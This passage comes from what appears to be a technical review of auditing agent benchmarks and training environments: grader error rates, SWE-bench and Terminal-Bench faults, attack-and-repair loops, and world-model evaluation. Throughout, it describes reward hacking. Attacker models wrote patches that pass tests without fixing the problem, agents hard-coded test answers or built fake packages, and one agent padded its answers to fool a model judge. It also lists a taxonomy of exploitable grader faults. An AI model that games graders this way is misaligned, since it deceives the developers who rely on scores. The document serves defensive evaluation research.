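Yao and colleagues allowed two attempts per task, so there is a 25% chance that a task GPT-5.4 solves half the time will be removed because both attempts fail, and a 49% chance for a task it solves 30% of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a developer needs about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success (29 attempts if p is 10%, 299 if p is 1%). However many attempts fail, the developer can't tell whether p is zero or just very small.

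Removing tasks that an agent has never solved does little harm to training at first, since the agent learns nothing from a task it always fails. The developer can set these tasks aside and try them again with a stronger agent. Removing them from a test does much more harm, because a test made up only of tasks that one model has solved cannot show what that model is unable to do. Such a test is also unfair to other models, since it leaves out tasks that they can solve and the first model could not, but includes tasks that only the first model can solve.

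An agent that games the grader once can also keep an impossible task in the collection, so Reflection had a model examine successful attempts.

It can be unclear why models never solve a task, as Agent World Model shows. Wang and colleagues trained models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 3,315 of its tasks. The models never solved 27.1%, 23.7% and 28.2% of the tasks respectively, although the largest had trained for only 32 steps. Wang and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the tasks are genuinely challenging.

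Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The two models that inspected 100 environments judged that bugs blocked 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks, respectively. If the same shares apply to the training tasks, and no blocked task was wrongly marked as solved, blocked tasks make up between 41% and 59% of the training tasks that were never solved. The rest could have been too difficult.

The results of stronger models also suggest a mixture of blocked tasks and difficult ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68.4% of the tasks that required one to three calls to the application's functions, and 71.8% of those that required four to six. If length were the main obstacle, it should have done better on the shorter tasks. Of the shortest tasks, 15.2% were solved by neither Claude nor GPT-5.1, which is close to the estimated share of blocked tasks. Of the tasks that required eleven or more calls, 69% were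 solved by neither model, and difficulty is the more likely explanation for most of these failures.

### Evidence from outside the agent's attempts

If a search like the one for the websites finds a route, the task is feasible, no matter how often agents fail. A task may still be feasible when the search finds no route, because the search has a step limit and cannot try every text that a user might type. A route also doesn't prove that the instruction describes the goal, and neither do the saved states in Explorer-Zero.

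Another approach is to start with the solution. For some of its software tasks, Reflection had an agent choose a substantial feature in a working program and remove it along with its tests. The task was to rebuild the feature from a description, so the removed code was already a solution. The program's other tests had to pass after the removal, and new tests of the feature had to fail without it and pass once it was restored.

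With this method, a copy of the removed code may survive elsewhere in the container, so Reflection scanned for copies and had other agents try to recover them. The description may also omit something the tests require, and the original code will still pass.

In the machine-learning tasks, the thresholds are weaker evidence of the same kind. Each threshold is a score that some method obtained on the data, so an agent should be able to match it. This would not be true of a target made up by a language model.

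People can also try a sample of the unsolved tasks. Suppose 2,000 tasks remain unsolved, and people attempt 100 of them at random and solve 40. The developer can then estimate that people could solve about 800, with a margin of error of roughly 200. The number of solvable tasks may be higher, since people also fail at tasks that can be solved. For example, on the unrepaired websites in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, people completed 36.9% of the tasks, while the search program found routes for 48.6%.

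Reflection used language models for a similar purpose. The models examined groups of attempts that had all failed and judged whether the cause was real difficulty, a vague instruction, a broken environment or a fault in grading. This is cheaper than employing people and can cover every unsolved task. But it relies on a model to recognise a sound task, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 often disagreed on that kind of judgement.

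### Invalid inputs in software testing

Software testers had already met these problems with generated pictures. To test an image classifier, a program makes small changes to a picture whose correct label is known, and looks for a version that the classifier gets wrong. The changed picture may be unrecognisable, or it may show something else, as when a handwritten 3 becomes an 8. In the second case the classifier may be right and the expected label wrong, just as when a reference solution no longer fits its instruction.

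*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) explains why invalid inputs aren't detected automatically. A program that calculates square roots can reject a negative number, but an animal classifier will label a picture of a car as an animal. The paper therefore defines a valid input as one that someone who knows the subject can confidently label from the intended set.

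One study tested five generators on three classification tasks, using two automatic validators and 220 human assessors. The validators accepted 84% of the generated inputs, but the original label was not always still correct. The validators agreed with the human assessors 78% of the time. An earlier study by Dola and colleagues had also found invalid inputs, but it covered only generators that alter individual pixels, used no human assessors, and did not check whether the labels still applied.

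Both validators use a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild the classifier's training pictures. If the network rebuilds a new picture badly, the validator rejects it as invalid. One of them, SelfOracle, lets the tester choose what share of normal pictures to reject by mistake, such as 1%. The validators performed poorly on visually complex pictures. They also wrongly rejected some simple pictures that people recognised easily but that looked unlike the training data. Rejecting these has much the same effect as rejecting every task that current agents fail, because it removes good tests of whether a classifier can cope with something new.

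## Checking and repairing the grader

A solvable task may still have a faulty grader. Reflection ran the reference solution, which should be right, and an empty attempt, which is certainly wrong. These two runs don't test the grader on the other work agents produce, including correct solutions that look nothing like the reference and wrong ones that come close to it.

### Two error rates

To test a grader, a developer needs attempts that someone has already found to be right or wrong by other means, such as a careful reading. The grader can then make two kinds of error:

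false-pass rate = wrong attempts accepted ÷ all wrong attempts

false-failure rate = correct attempts rejected ÷ all correct attempts

In the invented example near the beginning, the grader accepted 120 of 600 wrong attempts (20%) and rejected 40 of 400 correct ones (10%).

Many researchers instead report precision, the share of accepted attempts that are correct, and recall, the share of correct attempts that the grader accepts. Recall is 1 minus the false-failure rate. Precision is harder to interpret because it also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose both error rates are 5%. If the agent is right in 500 of 1,000 attempts, the grader accepts 475 correct attempts and 25 wrong ones, so its precision is 95%. If the tasks are harder and the agent is right only 20 times, the same grader accepts 19 correct attempts and 49 wrong ones, so its precision is 28%. A grader with high precision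 on easy tasks may therefore accept mostly wrong attempts on hard ones.

### Altering a correct solution

A program can turn one correct solution into many test cases for a grader by altering it. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) did this in *Gaia2* to test the grader for a benchmark in which agents work with simulated phone applications such as email and a calendar. The grader checks every action that changes something against a list of reference actions. Code checks exact values, order and timing, and a language model judges whether free text, such as the body of a message, is equivalent. The researchers altered the reference actions in ways known to keep the result correct or make it wrong, then checked that the grader's verdicts matched. For instance, a reworded message should still pass, but the same message sent to the wrong person should fail.

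This is quick, but Froger and colleagues acknowledge that it catches only the errors they anticipated, and that real attempts may look different. They also labelled 450 real attempts by hand. On these, the grader had 0.99 precision and 0.95 recall. A language model judging everything alone by the same criteria had 0.53 precision and 0.83 recall. Together with the overall rates of agreement, these figures imply that about a third of the attempts were correct. The model alone must have accepted about a third of the wrong attempts, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 for the full grader.

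Training can still expose faults that labelled attempts miss. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the grader for reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill its answers with complicated, code-like text that contained no information, and the model judge accepted it. They stopped this by adding a check on the style of the answer.

A good test result also applies only to the version of the grader that the developer tested. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited a collection that included Gaia2 tasks and found that several of them rejected correct reference solutions because an additional grading service ran under the wrong condition.

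In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) used a program to alter the outputs of reference solutions to 40 scientific tasks. The program scaled numbers, added noise, shuffled rows or removed values, producing 780 altered outputs. On 35 of the tasks, the grader rejected every output that was clearly wrong by more than its stated precision. Four of the other graders accepted outputs that were scaled or corrupted too much. The fifth checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it passed tables that were missing the locations it should have checked. Language models that tried to cheat on these tasks had not exploited any of the five faults. It is therefore useful to alter outputs as well as attack the grader, because an attacker looks for shortcuts and may never try an answer that is 30% too large.

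### Common faults

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews known cases of benchmark gaming and sorts the underlying faults into eight classes. The table describes the five that matter most here.

| Fault | How it leads to false passes |
|---|---|
| Shared workspace | The agent can change files or programs that the grader relies on |
| Visible answers | The agent can find the reference solution or the expected output |
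| Weak matching | The grader looks for certain words or a certain format, whatever the rest of the answer contains |
| Missing conditions | A wrong result meets every condition that the grader checks |
| Persuadable model judge | Text in the answer influences the language model that scores it |

The other classes include running the agent's code inside the grader and giving the agent permissions it doesn't need.

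The researchers also built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for these faults. The agent works out how a benchmark scores answers, searches the code for each class of fault, and then writes an attack. The attack has to go through the benchmark's official procedure and may use only information and actions available to a model taking the test. BenchJack found 219 faults in ten popular benchmarks, and on nine of them its attacks got almost perfect scores without solving any tasks.

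Most of the 219 faults affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The near-perfect scores came from faults that affected every task, such as a shared workspace. One such fault is enough to make a whole benchmark hackable, so the scores don't measure how good the tests for individual tasks are or how often ordinary agents cheat.

Wang and colleagues turned their classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions, the last group of which covers trial attacks before release. It adds to the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, published in 2025 by Zhu and colleagues, who examined τ-bench. That earlier checklist covers task validity, meaning an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity, meaning the grader's result matches what the agent achieved. Zhu and colleagues inspected benchmarks manually and found faults that overstated performance by up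 to 100%.

Such checks don't find every fault. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, went through human review, audits with language models and trial attacks before its release. Within months, according to Buchanan and colleagues, its users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks.

### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Rajan also made the most careful measurement of false passes in individual tasks, using SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 tasks, each based on a real problem report from an open-source Python project. The agent receives the report and the project's code and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The grader runs tests from the original developers' fix, which is the reference solution.

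For 49 of the tasks, Rajan asked a language model, the attacker, to write up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan gave the attacker the report, the tests that the patch had to make pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, with an instruction not to submit that fix. Rajan then ran the patches that the attacker was fairly confident about.

A passing patch may be correct, whatever the attacker intended, so Rajan compared each one with the reference. A program first looked for patches that matched the reference except for trivial differences such as spacing and comments. For the rest, another language model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and noted which of them the problem report described. Rajan ran the script twice on the reference, to exclude inputs whose results varied, and once on each patch. A task counted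 as hackable if a passing patch gave a different result from the reference on at least one input.

The table gives the share of the 49 tasks in each category. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs.

| Attacker | Some patch passes | A passing patch behaves differently | It differs on a case in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown the reference | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
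| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown the reference | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so a figure such as 22.4% depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It should be reported with the attacker's name, what the attacker could see, and how many attempts it made. Over its three runs with the reference, Sonnet 5.5 found a passing patch with different behavior for 35 of the 49 tasks (71%). An agent in training makes far more attempts, although it normally can't see the reference.

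The same caution applies to Terminal-Bench 2.0. BenchJack, which could read the grader's code, reached almost 100%. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to cheat but did not show them the code. This produced exploits for 47 of the 89 tasks (53%).

Comparing patches with the reference made the most difference when the attacker had not seen the reference. Then, 28 of the 91 passing patches (31%) were the true fix, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when the attacker knew which fix to avoid. Many of these problems need only a small change, so the shortest passing patch is often the correct one, and an attacker that hasn't seen the reference can't be sure of avoiding it. The attacker may also have memorized the fix from its training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding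 capabilities* (2026) shows GPT-5.2 reproducing the exact fix for one of Rajan's 49 tasks when given part of the problem description. Whichever explanation is right, an audit that counted every passing patch as an exploit would have reported 49% instead of 32%.

A patch that behaves differently from the reference isn't necessarily wrong, since the report may allow several behaviours. The last column of the table is therefore a stricter measure. Rajan also reports that a human review of Sonnet 4's passing patches found genuine cheats on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%). However, a script with a dozen inputs can miss a difference. The tasks came from only two projects, and with so few tasks the margin of error is more than ten percentage points.

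Rajan also checked whether models score higher on hackable tasks. Across 134 sets of published results, models passed the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run more often than other tasks of the same rated difficulty, by 28.6 percentage points. Most of this gap arose because the hackable tasks were easier to pass by any means, not because weak tests inflated scores. When Rajan compared them only with tasks that the attacker could pass by some means, the difference could have been due to chance. Combining the three runs gave a modest but statistically significant effect.

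### Wrong fixes that earned a reward

Weak tests harm training only if agents produce the wrong patches that the tests accept. To find out how often this happens, Rajan examined the public data behind the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. Its developers had fine-tuned it on 5,016 recorded attempts, each kept because its patch passed the tests, so the tests served as the reward.

Rajan ran the comparison on 873 patches whose text differed from the reference fix. Of these, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case that the problem report described. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873) and 91 to be harmless, often because they differed only in ordering or formatting. The other 18 were unclear.

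Some of the wrong fixes were clearly fitted to the tests. One handled only the exact path that the test used, and another recognised the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a table. Other wrong fixes were ordinary mistakes that the tests missed, such as a login service that no longer required a secure connection. Training rewards both kinds equally, so a developer who searched only for deliberate cheating would miss some of the harm.

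The 6.9% depends on a language model's judgement, and no person labelled any of the cases. A second model classified 56 of the same 60 patches as wrong, plus 32 others, so the rate is 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. The reference can also be at fault. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the problem report more closely than the reference did. With similar methods, Rajan found wrong fixes in 5.4% of 485 patches from a second training set and 2.3% of 384 from a third, so the rate varies between training sets.

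### Correct work that the grader rejects

Graders for the same kind of task also reject correct solutions. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

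In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a detail of the original fix. In one, the tests call a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features the description left out. For example, the developers of one project had fixed three problems in a single change, and the task described only the third while the tests checked all three.

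OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model often failed them, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were faulty. Three engineers had already checked each task in an earlier review meant to remove such faults.

A test that wrongly fails one model's solution can pass another model that has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced it. On such tasks, a higher score may show only that the model remembers more.

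OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Language-model agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks found 249. The largest disagreement was over tests that check too little, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Such faults are probably harder to notice because a wrong solution that passes produces no error to investigate.

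### Repairs that reject the reference

Graders are difficult to repair because adding a test to block a wrong solution may also block correct ones, and relaxing a test to admit correct solutions may let wrong ones through.

A language model can write the extra test, but the test needs checking. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for tests that would block particular wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a pass or fail result on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) failed. The failing tests had ordinary programming errors, such as importing code from the wrong place, or required the opposite of what the documentation said. A grader that included them would have rejected the correct solution.

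A useful repair test must pass on the reference and fail on the wrong patch. Rajan had a language model judge whether each test did both, then ran the tests to check. Running them gave a clear result in 61 of the cases where the model had judged that a test would block the wrong patch. The model was right in 31 of these. In another 14 the test failed on the reference, and in 16 it passed on both the reference and the wrong patch. Discarding tests that fail on the reference removes the first kind of mistake but not the second, and the model was still wrong in 16 of 42 cases after this step. In one run, it classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired when only one was.

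Running the tests takes few resources and works much better. Rajan later ran them throughout and obtained a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B. But each of these tests blocks only the patch it was written for, and it might reject a correct solution that differs from the reference.

### Attacking and repairing in a loop

Zeng and colleagues address both problems with a loop in which language models attack the grader, repair it, and attack it again. Before the loop begins, a program moves the grader into a separate sandbox, an isolated computer system that the agent can't change. Only files on a fixed list are copied across, and the program draws up the first version of this list from the files that the reference solution changes. If a model given the reference can no longer solve the task, the task drops out. Each of up to 15 rounds then goes as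 follows:

1. The attacker reads the grader's code and has three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task.
2. A judge decides whether a successful attempt cheated, so that the loop doesn't treat honest solutions as attacks.
3. The repairer studies the attack, along with the reference and other honest solutions. It can change the grader, the agent's workspace or the list of files, but not the instruction.
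4. The repair must pass three checks. A reviewer rejects it if it removes an important check or changes what counts as completing the task. All the stored honest solutions must still pass. A new agent, which has seen neither the grader nor the reference, must then solve the task.
5. If the repair fails a check, the repairer learns why and can try again. If it passes, the next round attacks the repaired grader.

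The final check is useful because the set of stored solutions is never complete. In a task to build an image classifier, one repair worked on all 11 stored solutions, but the new agent's program used a file that the repair had left off the list. The repairer then added the file.

The loop used GPT-5.6-Luna, and Zeng and colleagues tested the results with stronger models. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5's attempts succeeded on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The last three columns describe attempts in which the researchers told the model to cheat, so they don't show how often it would cheat without being told to.

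| State of the grader | Honest attempts | Told to cheat | Also given known exploits | Also shown the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| In a separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After the loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separation alone stopped most of the known exploits, which depended on interfering with the grader's programs. It hardly affected an attacker that could read the code and look for missing conditions. The loop reduced that attacker's success by a third, but at least one of the attacker's three attempts still worked on 71.6% of the tasks. The remaining gaps matter for training even if the agent never sees the code, because it can still learn about the grader from thousands of scores.

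Zeng and colleagues also ran the loop with parts missing.

| Version of the loop | Honest attempts | Attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.2% | 63.1% |
| No reviewer | 93.5% | 66.3% |
| No replay of stored solutions | 87.6% | 65.7% |
| No new agent | 91.5% | 73.2% |
| None of the three checks | 71.2% | 57.5% |
| Attacker cannot read the grader | 93.8% | 91.2% |
| No separate sandbox | 91.2% | 92.8% |

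Without any checks, the repairs blocked slightly more attacks but also blocked a fifth of the honest attempts. Removing a single check did much less damage, and only the replay of stored solutions clearly protected honest attempts by itself. The three checks must therefore overlap. The last two rows show that the loop needs both the separate sandbox and an attacker that can read the code.

Repeating the process also helped. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks per task and then made a single repair with the same kinds of checks, attackers with the code still succeeded 83.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the ten benchmarks that BenchJack had attacked. The patches stopped almost all of the original attacks, but when BenchJack attacked again, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Most of the others had flaws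 in their basic design, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process. After three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could hack fewer than 10% of the tasks in the four better-designed benchmarks, and none in two of them. A stronger attacker might still find exploits that BenchJack missed.

The loop was less effective on SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. On 155 of these, Opus 5's success rate when told to cheat fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, or from 98.9% to 74.2% when it could read the grader's code. Its success rate when attempting the tasks honestly fell from 95.3% to 90.3%. Some of the drop in honest success may be an improvement, because Zeng and colleagues counted an honest attempt as successful whenever the grader accepted it, and the original graders may have accepted some wrong solutions. Zeng and colleagues also relied on a language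 model to decide which attacks were real.

The method requires honest solutions, so it can't be used on tasks that no available model can solve. The researchers included only tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna could solve when given the reference. The method also starts from successful attacks, so it doesn't look for correct work that the grader already rejects.

### The cost of repairing a benchmark

Two large repairs in 2026 did include a search for rejected work. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1. In 57% of the 28, the instruction did not match the tests. In 43%, something outside the task, such as a software package or a website, had changed since the task's release. In 29%, the task did not have enough memory, time or other resources. Some tasks had more than one fault.

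Among 19 agents, repairing the tasks changed scores by up to 12 percentage points and moved some agents up or down by three places, though the overall ranking stayed much the same. Five tasks accounted for almost two thirds of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. The share of attempts at these five that passed rose from at most 15% to more than half, because the tests had been rejecting valid solutions.

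Language models did much of the searching, but people had to check their findings. Against the final list of 28 repairs, the automatic audit had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%, equivalent to flagging 35 tasks, of which 20 needed repair, and missing eight others. These figures may overstate the audit's accuracy, because its reports had helped to produce the list. The audit also did not reliably recognise faults caused by outside changes, so Buchanan and colleagues look for these by rerunning the reference solution. Because such changes can break a grader that was correct at release, it needs regular checks for as long as anyone uses it.

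*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives the best record of how much work human repair takes. Twenty-three engineers repaired 391 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks and discarded 89, working a total of 404 hours. The most common faults were in the grading setup or the environment (247 tasks) and in tests that required something the instruction did not mention (141).

The engineers' main rule was to correct the instruction and leave the tests alone. The instruction had to state every behaviour that the hidden tests checked, without explaining how to implement it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference, then solved the task from the new instruction, and the repair counted only if that solution passed. The second engineer had the same role as the new agent in Zeng and colleagues' loop. Since the engineers did not write new tests, they discarded 33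 tasks whose tests checked too little.

Dan and colleagues also grade each patch in a fresh copy of the system, so changes an agent makes outside the patch don't affect the grade. In their trials, a few agents that could not download a software package made a fake one. Their patches passed in the agents' own workspaces but failed in the fresh copy.

On the 642 remaining tasks, the best agent scored 99.4%, so the repaired tests rarely reject its work. They still accept some wrong work, which makes the score weaker evidence of correct work than it seems. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the repaired tasks, once with only the information an agent would have and once with the tests as well. For 23 of them, it found a wrong patch that passed. One of these patches was a table that listed an answer for each query in the tests. For another 35 tasks, some patch passed but Rajan could not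 determine whether it was correct.

At the rate of SWE-Bench Pro V2, repairing 10,000 generated tasks would take engineers about 5,500 hours. Zeng and colleagues' loop cost an estimated $1.65 per task on SETA, or about $16,500 for 10,000 tasks, not counting some of the calls to judges and reviewers. The loop is far cheaper, but it would leave most of the existing false failures, which the engineers mainly worked to fix.

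## Checking the simulator or learned world model

Even a perfect grader scores only what happens in the simulator. If the simulator is wrong, an agent may pass a task using a method that would fail in reality, or fail a task it could actually do.

### Fireballs that never formed

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent for a scenario in the shooting game Doom in which monsters across the room throw fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 attempts by a player that moved at random, and trained two neural networks on the recordings. The first compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and the second predicted the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small controller using the second network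 in place of the game.

In early experiments, the agent learned to move so that the monsters never fired during some attempts. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving, which the real game doesn't allow. The network was trained only on random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play seldom reaches. The agent's training rewarded it for reaching those situations, much as simulated evolution had rewarded creatures for exploiting physics bugs. The agent also received the network's internal state, which a player of the game never sees, and this made the flaws easier to find.

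They added randomness to fix this. The network predicts several possible continuations with a probability for each, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired, no matter what the agent did. At high temperatures, the fireballs moved unpredictably and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. The table gives average scores for agents trained at each temperature.

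| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moved at random averaged 210 in the real game, so the two agents with almost perfect scores in the learned game had learned nothing useful for the real one. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent scored higher in the real game than in the learned one.

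The score in the learned game doesn't help in choosing the temperature, because the agent that scores highest there does worst in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by running every agent in the real game.

*HaWMPO* (2026) describes a robot-training system that uses a different remedy. An additional network estimates how reliable each generated attempt is, and unreliable attempts count for less in training. The remedy depends on how well this network detects errors, and an agent might learn to produce unreliable attempts that the network rates as reliable.

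### Ranking robots in a generated world

Developers also want world models for testing robots, because each real trial occupies a robot and someone has to reset the scene. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) adapts the video generator Veo 2 for this purpose. The model takes the current view from four cameras and the robot's next positions, and generates what the cameras would show. The policy chooses its next movements from the generated view, and this repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

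The researchers tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. They ran the same 80 combinations of scene and instruction in the generated world and on real robots. Including further tests in altered scenes, they carried out more than 1,600 real trials. Results in the generated world ranked the eight policies accurately. The predicted success rates rose roughly in line with the real ones but were lower.

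To measure errors in ranking, they used the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j V(i, j)

Here n is the number of policies. V(i, j) is 0 if the model puts policies i and j in the right order. Otherwise, it is the difference between their real success rates. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 90%, 60% and 30%, and the model swaps the first two. The first two each have a violation of 0.3 and the third has none, so the average is 0.2. A perfect ranking scores 0. The researchers also calculated the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the predicted rates plotted against the real ones lie on a rising straight line.

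A world model can score perfectly on both measures and still be badly wrong. If it predicts 45%, 30% and 15% for these three policies, the violation is 0 and the correlation is 1, although every prediction is half the true rate. Predictions of 95%, 85% and 75% score just as well, yet they would make a policy that usually fails look almost ready for use. Agreement on rankings helps a developer choose between policies, but it can't show whether the chosen policy is good enough. Rankings are also easy to get right when the policies differ widely.

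For the altered scenes, an image editor added a coloured cloth, a small or large toy as a distraction, or a new object for the robot to handle. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with real objects. For their best policy, the model correctly predicted that a new object would hurt performance the most and distractions the least, with a rank violation of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. These figures come from only a handful of conditions. The videos also helped to explain the failures. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana.

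Choromanski and colleagues found that the model made errors when the robot touched objects, especially small ones. In one video, a new object spontaneously appeared while the gripper was handling another. Errors like this could make a failure look like a success, or the reverse, so a predicted success rate that is too low overall may still include false passes.

### Failed grasps that look successful

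Other robot world models usually predict success too often. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports this of the models it uses for comparison, and adds that a model may replay recorded movements accurately and still evaluate policies poorly. The actions in a replay are fixed, but in a test the policy reacts to each generated frame, so one wrong frame can change everything that follows.

*DreamTrue* (2026) shows which policies benefit from the optimism. The experimenters took 240 sequences of actions from four policies and compared the outcomes in generated videos with those in RoboTwin 2.0, a conventional simulator. For the baseline models, the best-fitting line was

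predicted success = 0.919 × success in RoboTwin + 0.087

On this line, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time is predicted to succeed 91% of the time, but one that succeeds 10% of the time is predicted to succeed 18% of the time. The models often showed the robot holding an object that it had failed to grasp. The *DreamTrue* model, which had extra training to follow the robot's actions faithfully, reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points.

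One cause of wrongly predicted success is a lack of failures in the training data. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested world models on failed attempts by a physical robot arm. When fine-tuning used only successful demonstrations, 90% of the predictions for these attempts looked like successes by an automatic measure. In a separate evaluation, the share was 33% for a model that had also trained on counterfactual failures. These show what happens when the robot acts differently, and the researchers confirmed them by execution.

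A model could reduce this share by always predicting failure, so Xu and colleagues also measured the gap between the scores of the model's predictions for real successes and for real failures. The gap was 0.124 after training on counterfactual failures, but 0.014 after training on the same number of failures collected from the policy's own attempts.

The grader can also make errors. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a language model that can interpret video graded the generated attempts. This grader correctly identified some faults in the world model, most of which occurred when the robot touched an object, but it also misjudged some videos.

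### Whether the policy fails for the right reason

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven robot world models reproduce the causes of policy failures, the stage at which they happen, and the conditions that bring them about. For comparison, the researchers ran the same policies from the same starting scenes in a conventional simulator for 30 tasks and on a real humanoid robot, the G1, for two tasks (sweeping up trash and collecting clothes).

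The main results come from 20 tasks in the RoboTwin simulator, with five policies and 50 attempts per policy on each task. They therefore show how well a world model imitates another simulator, which may itself be wrong. The researchers also repeated the reference runs to measure how much the results vary by chance. Two language models judged whether each generated attempt succeeded, an expert settled their disagreements, and two other experts labelled every failure.

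The first test divides failures into two types. In a planning failure, the robot chooses the wrong object or does things in the wrong order. In an execution failure, it attempts the right action but does it badly, for example by dropping a cloth. The frequency of each type is its share of all attempts, and the error is the difference in frequency, averaged over the two types.

Suppose a policy drops the object in 30% of reference attempts and picks the wrong object in 10%, while the world model shows 10% and 30%. Both have a 40% failure rate, so the model's success rate is right, but its error on the types of failure is 20 percentage points. A developer who trusted the model would work on the robot's choice of object instead of its grip. The actual average errors of the seven models ranged from 15.9 to 33.5 points. Repeating the reference runs gave an error of 6.1 points, so chance explains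 only part of the models' errors.

In the second test, experts recorded the stage at which each attempt went wrong, such as reaching, grasping or placing. The error is the sum of the differences from the reference across all stages and can range from 0 to 2. The models averaged between 0.633 and 0.817, compared with 0.094 for repeated reference runs. One task was to arrange blocks by size. In the reference simulator, one policy failed at grasping the small block in 66% of attempts and at placing it in 16%. In a world model called DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%.

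Zhang and colleagues also calculated how well each model tracked differences between the five policies. The best model for success rates, DW05, had a correlation of 0.597 with the reference simulator, but only 0.052 for the stages at which policies failed. Repeated runs of the reference simulator gave 0.942 for success rates and 0.903 for failure stages. DreamDojo's correlation for success rates was −0.307, so the accurate rankings in the Veo study don't carry over to every world model. Each correlation comes from only five policies per task. Three of these are versions of the same policy, which may make them harder to rank.

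### How far success falls at a boundary

The third test concerns small changes that turn success into failure. The researchers moved, turned or resized one object in steps and ran the policy ten times in the reference simulator at each step. They selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions in RoboTwin where the success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. They then remeasured the reference rates with new random seeds, so that a lucky first measurement would not exaggerate the difference.

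For each pair, Δ_ref is the change in success in the reference simulator and Δ_wm is the change in the world model. The test has two scores:

order accuracy = share of pairs where Δ_ref and Δ_wm have the same sign

gap error = average of |Δ_ref − Δ_wm|

An invented example shows why both are necessary. When someone moves a cup a few centimetres, a robot's real success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.2, while the world model predicts a fall from 0.85 to 0.75. The model correctly identifies the worse position, but it predicts a drop of 0.1 when the real drop is 0.7, so the gap error is 0.6. A developer using these predictions would probably think the robot could cope with the new position, where it actually fails four times in five.

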